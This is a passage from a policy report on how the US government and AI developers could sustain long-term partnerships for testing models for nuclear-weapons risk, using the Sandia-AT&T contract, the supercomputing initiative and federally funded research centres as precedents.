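The classifier was not necessarily seven models out of date when Anthropic announced it. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so a new leader may be hardly more dangerous than the last. The classifier also examines conversations, and the physics of a nuclear weapon does not change when a company releases a new model. Red-team results go out of date much faster, because a reassuring result for an older model is weak evidence about a newer one. NNSA's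 pilot tested Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by the time of the announcement Anthropic had also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

| Part of the work | What lasts | What the partners have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators | The main steps in developing a weapon change slowly | Add new signs when users find new ways to disguise questions |
| Secret test questions | Testers can put the same questions to each new model and compare the results | Replace questions that leak or become too easy |
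| Cleared staff | Knowledge of weapons and of earlier results | Learn how new kinds of model behave |
| Secure facilities | Buildings, networks and security approvals | Install new models and add computing power |
| Red-team results | A record for later comparison | Test every important new model, and retest after changes to its safeguards |
| Classifier | The software and the method of building it | Measure misses and false alarms again as conversations change |

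A lasting programme has its clearest advantage when time is short. A team that already has clearances, working computers and a set of questions could spend nearly all of the 30 days allowed by the June 2026 executive order on testing, while one an agency assembled for the occasion would still be waiting for clearances when the model came out.

### AT&T at Sandia, 1949–1993

The telephone company AT&T managed Sandia for 44 years without making a profit. Sandia is the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The University of California had been running the laboratory as a branch of Los Alamos and wanted to give it up. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* explains that the government chose AT&T because it was strong in both research and manufacturing. President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, in May 1949, and a new subsidiary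 called Sandia Corporation took over that November, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019).

*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), the official history, describes an unusual contract. Wilson insisted on taking no profit or fee, partly because the public might resent a company that made money from weapons. Sandia Corporation started with $1,000, which it invested in savings bonds. The government owned the buildings and equipment, paid nearly all the costs, and accepted liability for accidents, even those caused by the contractor's negligence. Until 1983, AT&T could sell the laboratory only communications equipment.

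AT&T supplied very few of Sandia's staff. When it took over the laboratory, 14 of the 1,742 employees were on loan or transfer from the company. The number on loan or transfer was about 70 in 1953 and 13 in 1987, when the laboratory employed 8,200 people. Sandia's permanent staff therefore held most of its knowledge of weapons.

This helped the laboratory survive AT&T's departure. In 1992 the company unexpectedly announced that it would leave when its contract expired in September 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*, AT&T had become more interested in profit and was worried that the Energy Department wanted contractors to accept liability for accidents and pollution. The Energy Department chose Martin Marietta, a defence company, as the new manager. Sandia Corporation became a Martin Marietta subsidiary and went on running the laboratory. The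 arrangement lasted because the government could replace AT&T, which had been a good partner for decades, without rebuilding the laboratory.

AT&T managed work on weapons that belonged to the government, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would be helping a laboratory test the company's own product. The government could not keep that product if the company left. AT&T's no-profit rule is easier to copy, at least for testing, because a company can lend a model for safety research without selling it.

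### Supercomputers after the end of nuclear testing

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The directors of the three weapons laboratories have to tell the president every year whether the weapons are safe and will work, so they needed another way to find out. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative brought the laboratories together with computer makers and universities to simulate the weapons instead.

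The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative had reached its main goals by the end of its tenth year of funding, in 2005, according to the official history, *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009). In the foreword, Dona Crawford, then head of computing at Lawrence Livermore, writes that separately funded projects could never have achieved the same results. However, Livermore commissioned the history, and nobody ran separately funded projects for comparison. The practical results are still well documented. Sandia and Intel built the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second (Sandia Lab News, 2024). Work under the initiative and its successor has continued for 25 years and has included joint purchases of computers by several laboratories (Department of Energy, 2023).

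The computer makers also had reasons to stay. IBM built five generations of supercomputers with the laboratories' help, and credits the programme with helping it recover from near-collapse in the early 1990s. Because several manufacturers took part, the laboratories did not depend on a single design. The directors' yearly statement also required the laboratories to keep answering the same question, whoever was president.

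AI safety work is harder to organise this way because the two sides' interests overlap less. A faster computer helped both the weapons designers and IBM's other customers, but a good safety test may delay a company's most valuable product. Progress is also harder to measure, because there is no equivalent for model safety of counting a computer's calculations per second. The government also has less to offer, because a $200 million agreement matters less to an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than supercomputer contracts did to IBM during its crisis.

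### Federally funded research centres

Federally funded research centres are the most established form of long-term partnership. The US has 41 of them, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Together they spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

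A centre gets special access to government data in return for having no conflicts of interest and not competing for other work, according to MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2023). This access can extend to companies' confidential data. Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) adds that an agency signs a contract for up to five years and can renew it after a review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Many federal limits on hiring and pay do not apply to centres, so they can offer AI specialists more than an agency can.

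Long contracts can also protect poor work. Gallo reports that Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004 after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. An AI company might consider this record when a laboratory asks for an unreleased model without safeguards. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of its research centres did not get yearly information on the centres' performance. Replacing a centre's operator is slow. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also said that most new contractors had performed no better than the old ones.

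These centres can examine a commercial model, but they can't change it without the developer. The conflict-of-interest rule would also make it very difficult for a frontier company to run a centre that tests frontier models. The centres are therefore a better precedent for the government's role in a partnership than for the company's.

Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new centres, and it limits how much staff time the existing ones can spend on Pentagon work. Pentagon officials told GAO that demand far exceeds the limit. CAISI might have an easier option, because its parent agency, NIST, already sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. The centre spent $23.6 million in federal research funds in fiscal 2024, more than twice CAISI's budget. NIST could ask it to take on some AI evaluation if the work fits the centre's stated purpose, or change that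 purpose if it doesn't.

### Objections to a long commitment

*Companies could gain influence over the people who examine them.* Sandia's history gives this worry some support. When Truman wrote to Wilson, the Justice Department was suing to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Wilson asked for assurances that the contract would not hurt AT&T in court, and came away thinking the government might not press the case. Furman writes that the Justice Department refused AT&T's request for a postponement, but the suit was effectively delayed until 1951. AT&T kept Western Electric in the 1956 settlement, and the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in later antitrust battles.

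None of this proves that AT&T received a favour in return for managing Sandia, but an agency that depends on a company has a reason to defend it. If NNSA relied on one AI developer for its safeguards, it might hesitate to tell the White House that the developer's next model was dangerous. The best protection is to have one team build safeguards with the company and a separate team, with its own budget and its own secret test questions, decide whether the model is safe.

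*Safety research could turn into weapons work.* When NNSA asked AI developers for ideas under the Genesis Mission, it treated faster nuclear weapons development and better non-proliferation as parts of the same job. The weapons laboratories employ people who know about both, so managers could easily move them from one to the other. The balance of work at federally funded centres has already shifted. Between 2007 and 2024, basic research fell from 38% to 21% of their federally funded research, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. These figures suggest that a sponsor's practical needs can gradually change what a centre does, though they don't show a move towards weapons. A separate budget for safety would make such a change visible, but a determined administration could still cut it.

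*Secrecy could keep useful findings from other researchers.* Companies already publish much less than they used to. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, whereas much of the best information now stays inside companies. Classified research would add another barrier. NNSA's shareable list of risk indicators lowers that barrier for Anthropic, and could do so for other developers. Outside researchers still can't see the list, so it helps companies more than universities.

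*The government could come to depend on one firm.* If NNSA and Anthropic stopped working together for good, NNSA would keep its indicators and its specialists' experience, but Anthropic would keep the classifier. That would leave NNSA worse off than the Energy Department was when AT&T left Sandia. Working with several companies would reduce the risk, though each would need its own security approvals, and Anthropic's took 18 months. The companies would also want a guarantee that the laboratory wouldn't share one company's secrets with another.

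*A new administration could end the programme.* AT&T managed Sandia under ten presidents, and the computing initiative lasted from Clinton's presidency into George W. Bush's. The work with Anthropic stopped about two years after the partnership began, because of an unrelated dispute. Both political parties accepted that the country needed reliable nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what AI safety requires. Congress could protect the money and the testing staff for several years. It could do less to keep a partnership going once officials and the company no longer trust each other, and the company may be the one to leave, as AT&T did.

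### Would another approach work better?

*In-house government research* avoids most company influence. Federal employees can see classified information, publish what the rules allow and study open-weight models without asking a company. But agencies have trouble paying the people they need and getting them security clearances, and a team that never works with developers would learn about new models late. In-house staff are most valuable for choosing tests and judging results, where independence matters more than the ability to change a model.

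*Independent institutes* can recruit more freely. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federally funded centres check the government's tests. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product and agencies make the decision. A nonprofit such as METR is freer than those centres to publish and to disagree with the Pentagon, but it would need access to secrets to test AI models on nuclear matters, and a company could still refuse to give it a model.

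*Mandatory testing* would solve that last problem. A legal duty would apply to every frontier developer, including one that had fallen out with the president, and no company could withdraw because it disliked a result. But a law can't create evaluators, and a company that does only what the law requires may hand over a model without explaining how it works. The law would also have to define which models and dangers it covers, and those definitions could soon become outdated.

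Two bills from 2026 would take a smaller step by requiring companies to report. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. A government laboratory could use these reports to decide what to test next. Fist and colleagues support legally requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks, but would let them decide what to publish about the general science of AI.

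Joint research is the best of these approaches when the solution requires both secrets and changes to a company's system, as the nuclear classifier did. It is a poor replacement for independent testing. If Congress required testing, companies might still choose joint research, because a better safeguard would help them pass.

### Terms that would make a commitment safer

Funding should be committed for longer than the research plan. A programme could have five years of funding, with a review before renewal, and change its research topics every six months, as AI Forge intends to. Specialists with security clearances could then plan a career, and the partners could drop problems that newer models had made irrelevant. Congress normally decides spending one year at a time, so it would have to make an explicit exception.

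At least three companies should be able to join on the same terms. NNSA could give each company the same indicators, let it build its own classifier, and compare how well the different methods work. If one company left, NNSA could continue with the rest. Staff who see one company's unreleased model should not work on a competitor's at the same time.

AT&T's contract also suggests that the office testing a company's models should buy nothing from that company beyond what it needs for the tests. Other parts of the Energy Department could still buy the models, but the testers would not have to worry about losing a tool they used every day, and the company could not use the research to sell to them.

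The agreement should also state which work it covers. If it covers only testing, security and safeguards, any weapons project would need a separate agreement and separate funding. Some experts will refuse to work on weapons but would gladly help prevent nuclear misuse, and this separation would let them.

Partners should agree on publication terms before they see any results. By default, they could publish the method and the main figures within six months, unless a classification official explains in writing what harm this would do. The company would have time to repair flaws first, but it could not suppress a result because it was embarrassing. For findings that have to stay secret, Congress could require a yearly statement like the one on nuclear weapons. The laboratory directors would tell the president and the relevant committees which frontier models they had tested and whether any could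 seriously help someone make a nuclear weapon.

A joint research agreement should also limit the company's liability. Western Electric and the other AT&T companies insisted on protection from accident claims when they negotiated the Sandia contract, and an AI company may want the same before it gives a laboratory a model without safeguards. The Sandia contract reimbursed almost every cost except those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's senior officers. A similar rule could cover accidents during joint tests, but it should not cover harm caused by the company's public product.

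Finally, each side needs a safe way to leave the agreement. AT&T kept running Sandia until its contract expired, which gave the Energy Department time to find a successor. An AI agreement could require six months' notice, during which the company would keep submitting new models and NNSA would keep answering questions about its indicators. Afterwards, NNSA would own the test questions and results, and the company could keep using the safeguards it had built. A president could still order an immediate stop, but officials would have to end the safety work deliberately rather than let it lapse with the company's other contracts.
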